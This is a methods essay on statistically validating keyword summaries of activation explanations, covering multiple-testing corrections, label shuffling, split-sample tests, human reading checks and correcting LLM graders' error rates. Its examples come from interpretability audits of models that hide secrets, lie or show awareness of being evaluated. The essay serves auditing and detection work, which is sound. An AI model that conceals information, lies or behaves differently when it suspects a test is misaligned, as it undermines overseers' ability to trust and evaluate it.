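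In 2009, brain researchers demonstrated the problem by putting a dead salmon in a scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that a standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotional situations, because nobody had corrected for the number of places tested. The paper adds an example using BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. Some components of its activations still correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive.

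### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$, so a word passes only if

$$p\le\frac{\alpha}{m}$$

For 3,000 words and a level of 5%, the limit is 0.000017, and $G^2$ must reach about 18.5 instead of 3.84. The chance of even one false keyword on the list is then at most 5%.

This guarantee depends on the p-values being right, and p-values from word counts often aren't. "Joseon" scores 118 on word counts, so it passes easily. Bestgen measured how often false keywords occur, using collections of texts in five national varieties of English. He shuffled the texts among the five collections 10,000 times, so that only chance differences remained. With the Bonferroni limit he used, only about ten of the shuffles should have produced any false keywords. All 10,000 did, even after a filter removed many unevenly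 spread words. The average was 170 false keywords per shuffle with the filter and 577 without it.

Counting activations deals with "Joseon". It appears for two of the 120 activations, one in each set. If the labels had nothing to do with the word, the chance that at least one of those two activations would be among the 20 targets is

$$1-\frac{100}{120}\cdot\frac{99}{119}\approx 0.31$$

This is the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, the probability that randomly assigned labels would give a result at least this extreme. "Joseon" would fail even if it were the only word tested. For "secret", with 16 of 20 activations against 8 of 100, the p-value is below one in ten billion.

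Fisher's test is also safer than $G^2$ with so few activations. A word that appears for five target activations and no reference activations has a $G^2$ of 19.1, which is above the cut-off, but its exact p-value is 0.00008, about five times the limit. A word absent from the reference set must appear for at least six of the 20 targets to pass the exact test.

Words that appear for fewer than six of the 120 activations therefore can't pass, so the analyst may drop them before testing. This makes $m$ smaller and the limit less strict for the rest. The filter is fair because it uses only the combined count, not which set each activation belongs to. Dropping words after seeing their scores isn't fair. Evert's R function *keyness* normally takes $m$ from the number of words in a single call, so an analyst who submits only the 20 most promising of 3,000 words gets a limit 150 times too lenient.

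### Accepting a share of false keywords

Bonferroni may be stricter than an exploratory summary needs. If 40 words are going to receive a closer look anyway, two false ones do little harm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure therefore limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false keywords among those that pass. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank $i$ at which

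$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the share the analyst will accept. Every word up to that rank passes. Here is an invented ranking of ten words with $q=0.05$. The four words not shown have larger p-values.

| Rank | Word | p-value | Limit at this rank |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | "evaluation" | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
| 2 | "benchmark" | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 3 | "grader" | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| 4 | "rubric" | 0.019 | 0.020 |
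| 5 | "puzzle" | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| 6 | "tone" | 0.12 | 0.030 |

"Rubric", the fourth word, is the last one below its limit, so the first four pass. "Grader" misses its own limit but passes because a later word meets its limit. Bonferroni would use a limit of 0.005 for all ten words and keep only "evaluation", while an uncorrected test would pass "puzzle" as well as the first four. Benjamini–Hochberg and Bonferroni set the same limit for the top word, but their limits diverge further down the list. With 3,000 words, the limit for the thirtieth is 0.0005 under Benjamini–Hochberg and 0.000017 under Bonferroni.

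### Words that occur together

Words in explanations are far from independent. "Final" and "token" nearly always appear together, and an activation whose explanations mention "Joseon" will probably have explanations that mention "dynasty" and "Korean" too. The Bonferroni correction is still valid when words are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary. If two words always occur together, testing both doesn't increase the chance of a false positive over testing one, but it still raises $m$ by one.

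Benjamini–Hochberg usually keeps the average false discovery rate within the limit when tests are positively correlated, but the false keywords are concentrated in a few analyses. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, shuffled the labels of real biological data so that every finding had to be false. In one dataset of about 65 metabolites, roughly 96% of 10,000 shuffles gave no findings. In a few of the other shuffles, as many as 85% of the metabolites appeared significant.

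A long list of keywords is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because even 60 words can all be wrong if they depend on the same few unusual transcripts. Kanduri and colleagues suggest checking how strongly the significant results correlate with each other. They also recommend a stricter variant, Benjamini–Yekutieli, as a compromise. It divides every limit by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$, which is about 8.6 for 3,000 words. It made large groups of false findings rarer and smaller, but it also missed more real effects.

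Another option is to limit bunches of false positives directly. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) tests around 10,000 text features at once, sometimes on only a few hundred texts. One of its methods limits the chance of $k$ or more false positives, with $k$ set by the researcher. Another limits the chance that the share of false positives in the list exceeds a chosen level, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg limits only the average share. For a summary of ten words, an analyst who can accept one false positive might set $k$ to 2.

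### Shuffling the labels

An analyst can also get a cut-off from the explanations themselves, without a textbook distribution:

1. Put all 120 activations together, each with its ten explanations.
2. Label 20 of them "target" at random and the other 100 "reference".
3. Score every word exactly as in the real analysis, and write down the largest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
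5. Set the cut-off at the value that the largest score exceeded in only 5% of the shuffles.

A word above this cut-off in the real data scores higher than the top-scoring word in 95% of the shuffles, so the analyst needs no further correction for the number of words. The method also accounts for words that occur together. For example, "final" and "token" get nearly the same score in every shuffle, so including both barely changes the maximum. To allow for $k-1$ false positives, the analyst records the $k$-th largest score from each shuffle rather than the largest.

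Statisticians call this the Westfall–Young method, though it usually records the smallest p-value instead of the largest score. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) compares it with an ideal procedure based on the true dependence between the tests, and gives conditions under which it performs about as well when there are many tests.

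The cut-off still depends on whether the analyst counts words or activations. With word counts, "Joseon" scores at least 118 whenever the activation with its 40 occurrences gets the label "target", which happens in one shuffle out of six. The cut-off therefore can't be below 118, and "secret" fails with its score of 70.5. Bestgen had the same problem when he took his cut-off from the largest scores. Only 31 of about 1,070 keywords passed, and he lost plausible American spellings such as "color" and "center". With activation counts, no shuffle can give "Joseon" more than 7.3, so it no longer raises the cut-off for the other words.

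Another solution is to compare each word only with its own shuffled scores, as Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, does. If $r$ of $B$ shuffles give the word a score at least as high as its real one, its p-value is

$$p=\frac{r+1}{B+1}$$

This would give "Joseon" a p-value of about 0.17 on word counts without affecting "secret". It takes a lot of computing, though, because the smallest possible p-value with $B$ shuffles is $1/(B+1)$, so reaching the Bonferroni limit for 3,000 words takes at least 59,999 shuffles. Mildenberger suggests starting with a few thousand and continuing only for the words that still look promising.

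He tried the method on 1,844 transcripts from the Irish parliament. Under the ordinary log-likelihood test, about 40% of the 193,170 different words were significantly more common in one decade than in the other. When he assigned the transcripts to the decades at random, that test usually still flagged far more than 5% of words, while his own test rarely did.

Shuffling the labels makes sense only if each activation could have been in either set. If ten of the 20 targets came from one transcript, the analyst should move those ten together. If both sets mix chats with other documents, the analyst should shuffle labels separately within each type, much as Mildenberger proposes for tweets and newspaper articles. If two models were run on the same prompts, the analyst can swap the models' labels within each prompt. Having few independent units also limits the number of possible shuffles. Five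 target transcripts and five reference transcripts allow only 252 arrangements, so no word can have a p-value below about 0.004.

### Comparing the reference set with itself

The second check uses only the reference activations. The analyst draws 20 of the 100 at random as a mock target set and compares them with the other 80, using the same rules and cut-off. Any keywords are false positives, since both groups came from the same source. The average number of keywords over a few hundred draws is an estimate of how many would appear by chance in the real comparison. If the real comparison gives 40 keywords and the mock ones average six, about 15% of the real list is probably due to chance. Bestgen made a similar calculation from his shuffles and got 16%.

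The average shouldn't be reported alone, because of the bunching that Kanduri and colleagues found. An average of six could mean about six keywords in every draw, or none in nine draws and 60 in the tenth. In the second case, a real list of 40 keywords would be weak evidence, because one of the ten draws produced a longer list.

Unlike shuffling all 120 activations, this check leaves out the targets and their real keywords. With those included, a shuffle that happens to group several activations with "secret" can raise the cut-off slightly. But 100 reference activations contain only five non-overlapping groups of 20, so hundreds of draws are not independent tests. The estimate will be too low if the reference activations are more alike than the targets are.

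Both checks test only whether a result could be due to chance. If every target activation came from a chat and every reference activation from a web page, "structured" would pass both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the chance correlations in the random BERT model, but some other results are large compared with chance, yet no larger than those from a network with random weights. Detecting that problem requires a better reference set.

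### Stability of the top ten

A word may pass the cut-off but rank high because of only one or two activations. The cluster bootstrap shows how often each word returns to the top ten in new samples, but a quicker test is to leave out each of the 20 target activations in turn and make a new list each time. "Joseon" disappears altogether from one of these 20 lists. The share of activations with "secret" is 80% in the full set and stays between 79% and 84% whichever activation is left out.

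Published summaries usually show a fixed number of words, and the words in ninth and twelfth place may have almost the same score. Printing each word's median rank over the resamples, along with how often it made the list, would be more informative. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) similarly fits several regressions and sorts text features by their median position, which favours those that rank high consistently.

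High stability can come partly from overlap between resamples. Torrielli and colleagues chose the best of 247 scores for picking token positions, separately for 14 combinations of dataset and model. They repeated each choice on five overlapping portions of the transcripts, and all 70 choices gave the same pair of signals as the full data. That is reassuring, but some agreement was to be expected because any two portions shared three-quarters of their transcripts. A list can also be stable but uninformative, such as a raw frequency list headed by "structure", which would hardly change from one resample to the next.

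### Finding words in one half and testing them in the other

An analyst who picks a keyword from a set of explanations and calculates its p-value on the same set has to correct for every word that might have been picked. Picking the keyword from one set and testing it on another avoids this. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) recommends splitting the data in this way for social science, where researchers often read texts to work out categories and then measure an effect on those same categories. It warns that using the same texts for both steps can lead even well-intentioned researchers to mistake noise for an effect, and that others could redefine what they measure until they get the result they want.

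In the invented example, the analyst could set aside ten target and 50 reference activations, use the rest to choose ten words, and test only those words on the activations set aside. The Bonferroni limit then rises from 0.000017 to 0.005. A word absent from the reference half now has to appear for three of ten target activations, instead of six of 20. Both are 30%, so halving the data does little harm at this stage. However, a word also has to be common enough in the discovery half to make the shortlist.

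The analyst has to split the explanations by activation, or by transcript if several activations come from the same transcript. A random split would probably put some of the nine explanations that mention "Joseon" in each half, so the second half would seem to confirm the first.

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives more practical detail. Egami, Fong and colleagues split the data equally by default, but with a large collection of consumer complaints they used only 10% for discovery and kept 90% for the test. The test portion can be used only once, and even routine steps such as cleaning the text must be decided without looking at it. They also advise writing down the labels, example texts and keywords before opening the test portion.

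They learned how much the labels matter from one of their experiments. They asked 1,000 people what should happen to a man who had entered the United States illegally. They used half of the answers to find topics, which they sorted under "prison", "deport" and "allow to stay". When they applied the topics to the other half, they found that some labels were wrong. Relabelling then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they repeated the survey with 1,000 new people. This time two of the researchers labelled the topics independently and agreed on the labels before looking at the test answers.

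Repeating a test is usually easier with explanations than with a survey, because the analyst can often draw new activations from the same source. The new data should match the scope of the claim. Torrielli and colleagues found that the combination of signals they had chosen for the Taboo models beat the best single signal on new transcripts from the same models. But on a model left out of the selection, the combination did worse on average than a single signal chosen the same way.

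### Fixing the analysis in advance

A correction for 3,000 words does not cover the analyst's other choices. Someone who tries three reference sets, two ways of merging word forms and two scores has produced twelve lists, and may report the one that looks best. A plan written beforehand prevents this. It should state the reference set, the unit of counting, the rules for merging words, the score, the cut-off, the number of samples, and any words the analyst expects to find, with the direction of the expected difference. Carlson argues that automating the analysis leaves the researcher few choices, which makes them easy to register in advance. Reporting how many times the explanations were sampled also helps, since an analyst can keep drawing new sets until the word they want appears.

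Torrielli and colleagues combined a planned test with exploratory ones. They tested 13 signals that might predict which token positions have explanations about a threat. Before the main runs, they chose one as the primary signal for two of the four datasets because it had done best in a pilot. This signal measures how differently a model's attention heads weight earlier tokens. They treated it as confirmatory and did not correct it for multiple tests. They treated everything else as exploratory and corrected it with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at $q=0.05$.

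They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a relevant position above an irrelevant one, so a useless signal scores 0.5. As controls, they scored random numbers, which got 0.486 to 0.505, and the real signals with relevance labels shuffled between positions, which got 0.490 to 0.509. These results suggest that the procedure doesn't make useless signals look informative. But shuffling the labels of single positions breaks up the transcripts, so this control may understate how far scores can stray from 0.5 by chance when neighbouring positions resemble each other.

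Of the 182 combinations of signal, dataset and model, 162 passed the correction. One of those 162 differed from 0.5 by only 0.004, on a dataset with more than half a million positions. With that much data, even a negligible difference can pass, so a keyword list needs a minimum difference as well as a p-value.

Registering the primary signal left unclear what it measured. For one model on the lying dataset, the signal scored 0.717 when the researchers pooled all positions and 0.510 when they compared positions within each transcript. The higher score came from differences between parts of the conversation, such as system messages and replies. An auditor choosing positions within one transcript would have gained almost nothing from the signal. A plan for a keyword summary can fail in the same way if it specifies which words to test but not whether to compare them across or within transcripts.

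## Checking what the keywords mean

A keyword can pass every test against chance and still mislead readers. Suppose "evaluation" is far more common in the explanations of one model's transcripts than in the reference set, and the difference persists in new samples. A reader may conclude that the model suspects it is being tested. But the explanations might be about a doctor's evaluation of a patient. More sampling wouldn't reveal this, because the word would have the same meaning in the new explanations.

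Content analysts, who sort texts into categories and count them, distinguish reliability from validity. Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on content analysis, calls a measurement reliable if other people who repeat it get the same result, and valid if it captures what it is meant to. A reliable measurement can still capture the wrong thing, though an unreliable one is unlikely to be valid. Two analysts who use the same program to count "evaluation" in the same texts will get the same number, but both can be wrong about what it means.

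### Why each use needs its own check

Grimmer and Stewart argue in *Text as Data* (2013), an influential guide for political scientists, that automated methods are "no substitute for careful thought" and that researchers have to validate them again for each application. All such methods simplify language, for example by ignoring word order. A simplification that is harmless for one question may be disastrous for another, and the researcher can't tell which by studying the method alone. One example is the use of word lists to measure how negative a text is. General-purpose lists count "cancer" and "crude" as negative, but a hospital company can mention cancer in its earnings reports, and an oil company can mention crude, without reporting bad news.

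Good results with one verbalizer on chats are therefore weak evidence of how well another verbalizer works, or how well the same one works on computer code. The analyst has to repeat the check when the verbalizer, the type of text or the question changes.

Researchers often skip this step. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers that introduced new topic models, which are programs that find themes in a collection of documents. All 40 claimed that their themes made more sense than those of earlier models, but none had systematically checked this with people. They relied on automatic scores, and about three-quarters didn't say which reference corpus they used to calculate them.

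*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in 93 papers on labelling social-science texts with language models. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those disregarded validation. Only four papers mentioned that wrong labels could lead to wrong conclusions in a later statistical analysis. Both reviews cover people who develop or test methods, so they don't show how careful ordinary users are. But communication researchers have the same worry about their own field, and *Automated Content Misclassification Causes Bias in Regression. Can We Fix It?* cites Baden and colleagues (2022) and Grimmer and Stewart on this point.

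### What people see in a list of words

Topic models are a useful precedent because researchers also present topics as lists of words. A topic assigns a probability to each word in the vocabulary, and researchers usually print the most probable words and decide what they have in common. People are good at finding connections between words, so in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues designed two tests that a reader can fail.

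In the first test, word intrusion, a reader sees six words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so readers can't pick it out just because it is rare. Most people quickly pick "apple" from "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", but can only guess when the words are "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire". The score is the share of readers who find the intruder.

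The second test, topic intrusion, checks whether topics fit documents. A reader sees a document's title and first few sentences, along with four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. The model has assigned three of the topics to the document, and the fourth is drawn at random from those with low probability for that document. The reader has to pick the topic that doesn't fit.

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia, and had eight paid workers do each task. The correlated topic model usually predicted unseen documents best but did worst at word intrusion. The researchers suggest that its topics overlap, so an intruder from one topic may fit quite well in another. A good statistical fit therefore didn't guarantee lists that people could make sense of. An NLA's reconstruction score is also a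 measure of fit and has a similar weakness.

Readers can also reject words that belong to a topic. One topic of political words included "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked it as the intruder. The researchers had removed all proper nouns because early versions of the task required too much general knowledge. An analyst who removed proper nouns from explanations would lose words like "Joseon", so the readers need to know the subject.

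#### Automatic scores for coherence

Human tests are slow, so developers of topic models switched to automatic scores of coherence, which is how well the words in a list go together. The most common is normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For two words $w_i$ and $w_j$ it is

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)}$$

where $P(w_i,w_j)$ is the chance of finding both words close together, typically within ten words of each other, in a reference corpus. A topic's score combines all pairs of its top words. An earlier study had found that NPMI agreed with human judgments, but it used older kinds of topic model.

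Hoyle and colleagues repeated the comparison with one older model and two based on neural networks. One of the neural models was clearly the best by NPMI, but human judgments didn't match that ranking and varied by task. That model did better at word intrusion, but the older model did better when readers rated lists on a three-point scale. The correlations between automatic and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task, the texts and the reference corpus. When people saw no meaningful difference between two sets of topics, even the best automatic scores differed significantly about a fifth of the time.

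This is partly because NPMI tends to score specialised vocabulary higher. Readers said they knew the words more than 90% of the time for two models, but only 70% of the time for the one with the highest NPMI score. When the researchers excluded answers from people who didn't know the words, that model's human scores rose considerably.

Other lists failed because readers didn't know where the words came from. One list, which included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "listed" and "broker", describes the newspaper's property listings very well but looks like a mixture. Only 23% of readers found the intruder, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. A topic drawn from death notices scored the same.

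The opposite error is more likely with explanations. "Tone", "register", "genre", "structure" and "format" clearly belong together, and any reader would notice "carrot" among them. A list of format words would therefore pass a coherence test, whether scored by people or software, even though it contains almost no information about the activations.

### Reading keywords in context

The simplest check is to read the sentences that a keyword came from. Linguists call a list of such sentences a concordance. For each activation whose explanations contain the keyword, the analyst picks one of those explanations at random, so that an activation that repeats the word many times doesn't dominate. The analyst then shuffles the sentences from the target and reference sets into one unlabeled list, and two readers sort them by meaning. Finally, the analyst restores the labels and counts how often each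 meaning appears in each set.

For "secret" in the invented example, which appeared for 16 of 20 target activations and 8 of 100 reference activations, the result might look like this:

| Invented meanings of "secret" | Target activations (of 20) | Reference activations (of 100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Someone in the text is hiding something | 12 | 1 |
| A password or access code | 3 | 5 |
| A secret ingredient, a secret garden and so on | 1 | 2 |

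These counts support the summary that the explanations often describe someone hiding something. Swapping the first two rows of the target column would not change the word's keyness score, but the summary should then be that the transcripts contain passwords. The table also shows that "someone in the text" may be a character in a story. It is worth using a separate category to record whether the explanation attributes the secret to the model or to someone else.

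The readers should write down their categories before they see the labels, for the same reason that they should group synonyms in advance. They should include a category for sentences they can't interpret, because explanations are clipped and sometimes garbled. Someone who has to choose between "hiding something" and "password" will put unclear cases in whichever category supports the theory.

Ten keywords, each found for about 20 activations, give about 200 sentences, which two people can sort in an afternoon.

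### Matching lists to their objects

Reading in context checks one word at a time. To check whether a whole list describes its object, the analyst can adapt the topic-intrusion test:

1. Take 20 transcripts of the same type and make a keyword list for each from its own explanations.
2. Show a reader one transcript with four lists in random order. One list belongs to the transcript and three belong to others.
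3. Ask which list belongs to it, and whether the reader knows the words.
4. Do the same for all 20 transcripts, with readers who don't know what the analyst hopes to find.

A reader who guesses will be right for about five transcripts. The chance of guessing nine or more correctly is about 4%, so nine is a reasonable minimum for a single reader. Adding readers gives a better estimate for these 20 lists, but it doesn't replace adding more transcripts, because several readers may succeed or fail on the same list for the same reason.

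The three wrong lists should come from transcripts similar to the one that produced the right list. If the right list comes from a chat about medicine and the others from computer code, readers will be able to identify it from a single word. For comparison, the analyst can run the test with lists sorted by raw frequency. These lists mostly contain format words, so readers should do little better than guessing. If they still do well, the test is too easy.

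Keywords copied from the transcript also make the matching test too easy. A reader can match "carrot" to a prompt about a carrot, but so could a program that searched for the word. Repeating the test without words that occur in the transcript shows how much the rest of the list contributes. Even then, a high score shows only that a list picks out the right transcript. Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing it correctly, and the same distinction applies to keyword lists.

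#### Control lists

A summary of many activations can't be matched to a single transcript, but the analyst can mix the real keyword list with control lists and ask readers to name the theme of each. Hoyle and colleagues did something similar in their rating task, where they showed 16 fake topics made of random words along with 40 real ones, partly to identify careless respondents.

Random words are an easy control because nobody expects them to make sense. Mock comparisons within the reference set provide a harder one, since their top words come from real explanations but stand out only by chance. If readers name a theme for these lists as readily as for the real one, finding a theme in the real list is weak evidence.

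Detecting smaller differences takes more readers. Hoyle and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 15 per topic to compare models reliably, and concluded that the eight in earlier studies were too few. If half the readers pass a list, the margin of error for that share is about 35 percentage points with eight readers and 25 points with 15 readers.

#### Testing the label

Readers of a summary usually remember the heading, such as "deception", better than the ten words under it. Luwei Ying, Jacob Montgomery and Brandon Stewart developed crowdsourced tests for such headings. People see a document with several labels and choose the label that fits best or the one that doesn't fit.

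The same test works for explanations. The analyst labels several keyword lists, then shows readers one explanation at a time and asks which label fits. The wrong labels have to be plausible. For explanations about a model withholding a password, readers will easily choose "deception" over "cookery", but they might choose "following instructions" over "deception", and that label would lead someone reading the summary to a very different conclusion.

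### Language models as readers

Analysts increasingly give these jobs to another language model, which can group synonyms, name a theme, or mark which of 10,000 explanations mention a test. Its answers need checking too, since the judge model discussed earlier wrongly reported format labels as a finding.

Each such job involves choices, including which model to use and how to word the request. Baumann and colleagues measured how often these choices change a conclusion. They took 37 human-labelled tasks from published social-science datasets and had 18 language models repeat them with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, once with the human labels and once with each set of machine labels. They counted an error when a result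 was significant with only one of the two sets of labels, or when the two results pointed in opposite directions.

| Source of the labels | False positives | Missed differences | Overall error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model | 26% | 59% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 31% |

The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, and includes reversed results. GPT-4o missed far fewer differences than the small model, but produced just as many false positives. In one task, some model and prompt combinations labelled texts with an accuracy score (F1) of 93% but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

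These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably make fewer labelling errors. The test is also strict, because a p-value that moves from 0.049 to 0.051 counts as an error. Error rates were highest for results close to the threshold, at around 70%, but they were still substantial for results far from it, which the strictness of the test can't explain.

A researcher who wants a particular answer can usually get it by choosing among models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one is significant. In LLM hacking, the choices affect the data before the analysis begins.

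General features of the prompts, such as whether they contained examples, explained less than 1% of the variation that the researchers could account for. Even when a feature makes little difference on average, small changes in wording can still affect individual results unpredictably, so trying other prompts is necessary even if the first is well written.

Baumann and colleagues also found no link between how well human labellers agreed on a task and how often machine labels led to wrong conclusions. They warn against assuming that a model can do a task just because people find it easy. This result is less certain than the others because they had removed most texts that people disagreed on, and labellers agreed perfectly on many of the remaining tasks.

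The analyst can specify the model and prompt for a keyword summary in the plan written before the analysis, along with two or three alternatives, and report all the results. If one prompt groups "careful", "guarded" and "secretive" under concealment and another puts "careful" under style, the reader should see both rankings. The analyst can also plant a word or theme, like the one that jaisood's judge missed, and check whether the model detects it.

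### Correcting a grader's error rate

A grader here is a model that answers a yes-or-no question about each explanation, such as whether it mentions a test. When few explanations have the feature being checked, there are many more chances for a wrong yes than a wrong no, so the grader's mistakes don't cancel out.

Let $p$ be the true share of explanations that mention a test, and $q$ the share that the grader marks. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of true mentions that it marks, and its specificity $c$ is the share of other explanations that it correctly leaves unmarked. The marked explanations are partly true mentions and partly false alarms, so

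$$q=s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{q-(1-c)}{s+c-1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%, and marks 5% of the explanations. Then

$$p=\frac{0.05-0.03}{0.95+0.97-1}=\frac{0.02}{0.92}\approx 0.022$$

The grader marks 500 of 10,000 explanations (5%) as mentioning a test, but only about 217 (2%) do. It finds 206 of those and wrongly marks 294, or 3%, of the other 9,783. More than half of its marks are therefore wrong, although it classifies about 97% of all the explanations correctly. If it had marked 50% instead of 5%, the corrected figure would be 51%, so its errors would barely change the estimate.

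The correction depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. This table shows the true share for a grader that marks 5%:

| Specificity | Sensitivity 95% | Sensitivity 80% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 96% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 97% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 4.3% | 5.1% |

At these rates, measuring specificity to within one percentage point takes well over a thousand hand-labelled explanations, and a one-point error roughly halves or doubles the estimate.

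The grader's error rates can also differ between the target and reference sets. Suppose no explanation in either set mentions a test, but the grader wrongly marks 5% of explanations of chats and 2% of explanations of other documents as mentioning one. The measured rates will then differ by three percentage points. Adding more explanations would only make this false difference more statistically significant. The analyst therefore has to estimate the grader's error rates for each set from explanations in that set.

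### Correcting with a hand-labelled sample

The formula assumes that the error rates from one sample apply to the explanations under study. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, avoid this assumption by hand-labelling a sample of the study's own texts. The main requirement of their method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), is that every text had a known, nonzero chance of being picked for hand-labelling.

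For each explanation $i$, let $Y_i$ be the label a careful person would give it, $R_i$ be 1 if somebody labelled it by hand and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ the chance that it would be picked. The analyst uses the hand-labelled explanations to train a simple model that predicts $Y_i$ from the grader's answer and anything else that may help. If $\hat g_i$ is that prediction, the corrected label is

$$\tilde Y_i=\hat g_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-\hat g_i)$$

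For most explanations nobody has checked the label, so $R_i$ is 0 and the formula returns the prediction unchanged. For the others, the second term adds the prediction's error, multiplied by $1/\pi_i$ to represent similar explanations that nobody checked. If an explanation has a 4% chance of being picked, its error is multiplied by 25. On average $R_i/\pi_i$ equals 1, so the two predictions cancel and only $Y_i$ is left, however inaccurate the grader is. A single corrected label can be an impossible value, such as −9, but the average of the corrected labels is a sound estimate of the true share. The method splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the rest, so that no label influences its own prediction.

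*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same idea. In its basic form, it takes the share the grader marks and subtracts the grader's average error in the hand-labelled sample.

An invented example shows how they compare. A grader marks 500 of 10,000 explanations. The analyst labels 400 random ones by hand, of which the grader had marked 20. Of those 20, eight really mention a test, and so does one of the 380 that the grader had left unmarked. The true share is therefore about 9 in 400, or 2.25%. All the methods give roughly this answer, but with different precision:

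| Use of 400 hand labels | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Hand labels alone, ignoring the grader | 0.7 |
| Grader's share minus its average error | 0.9 |
| DSL, with predictions based on the grader's answer | 0.6 |
| DSL, with 200 labels from marked and 200 from unmarked explanations | 0.4 |

Subtracting the average error does worse than ignoring the grader, because the method treats each mark as a real mention and most marked explanations are false alarms. DSL learns from the hand labels that a marked explanation has only a 40% chance of containing a real mention. Checking more of the marked explanations helps further, because they account for most of the uncertainty. But the sample is then no longer representative, and about 20% of it would be real mentions. Correcting for the known chances of being picked, 40% for marked explanations and 2.1% for unmarked ones, brings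 the estimate back to around 2%.

These standard errors treat explanations as independent. If several come from one activation or transcript, the grader may make the same mistake on all of them. The hand-labelled sample should therefore cover many transcripts, and the standard errors should allow for clustering.

#### How well the corrections work

Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 17 collections of texts, using machine labels and 100 hand labels to estimate how common each category was. For misinformation, 78% of the machine labels were correct. Without correction, the estimated share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value in fewer than 1% of trials. DSL nearly eliminated the average error, and its interval contained the true value in 96% of trials.

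Hand labels alone did that too. Adding machine labels helped by reducing the typical error from 5.0 points to 4.3. For toxic language, where the machine labels were right only 57% of the time, it fell only from 5.0 to 4.9. Bad labels do no harm under DSL, but they save little work. The language model in these tests was weak by today's standards, so a current model should save more.

Baumann and colleagues reported less favorable results. In their tests, adding hand labels to uncorrected machine labels gave false positives 30% to 38% of the time. Corrections such as DSL greatly reduced this rate, but increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 hand labels alone gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20%.

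The two papers are more consistent than they seem. Uncorrected intervals are too narrow, so a correction widens them, and analysts then miss more differences. Both papers show that most of the protection comes from the hand labels. An analyst with a few hundred explanations can label them all and do without the grader. With 50,000, a grader plus a corrected sample makes more sense, provided the grader is good at this task.

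### The grader for evaluation awareness

These corrections matter for the any-of-50 measure of evaluation awareness. The grader agreed with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues on 97% of 186 explanations, which means they disagreed on five or six. With so few disagreements, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 93% to 99%.

A single figure for agreement doesn't reveal sensitivity or specificity, because it mixes them in proportions that depend on the sample. If only 5% of the explanations had mentioned a test, a grader that always answered no would have reached 95%. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this by comparing the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

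$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

With five disagreements, alpha would be about 0.95 if half of the 186 explanations mentioned a test, but about 0.74 if only ten did.

The 97% also cannot simply replace specificity in the formula. The grader marked 4% of ordinary coding sessions, which implies a specificity of around 99.9% on that kind of text if its mistakes are independent. The hand-graded sample presumably contained more borderline cases than ordinary sessions do.

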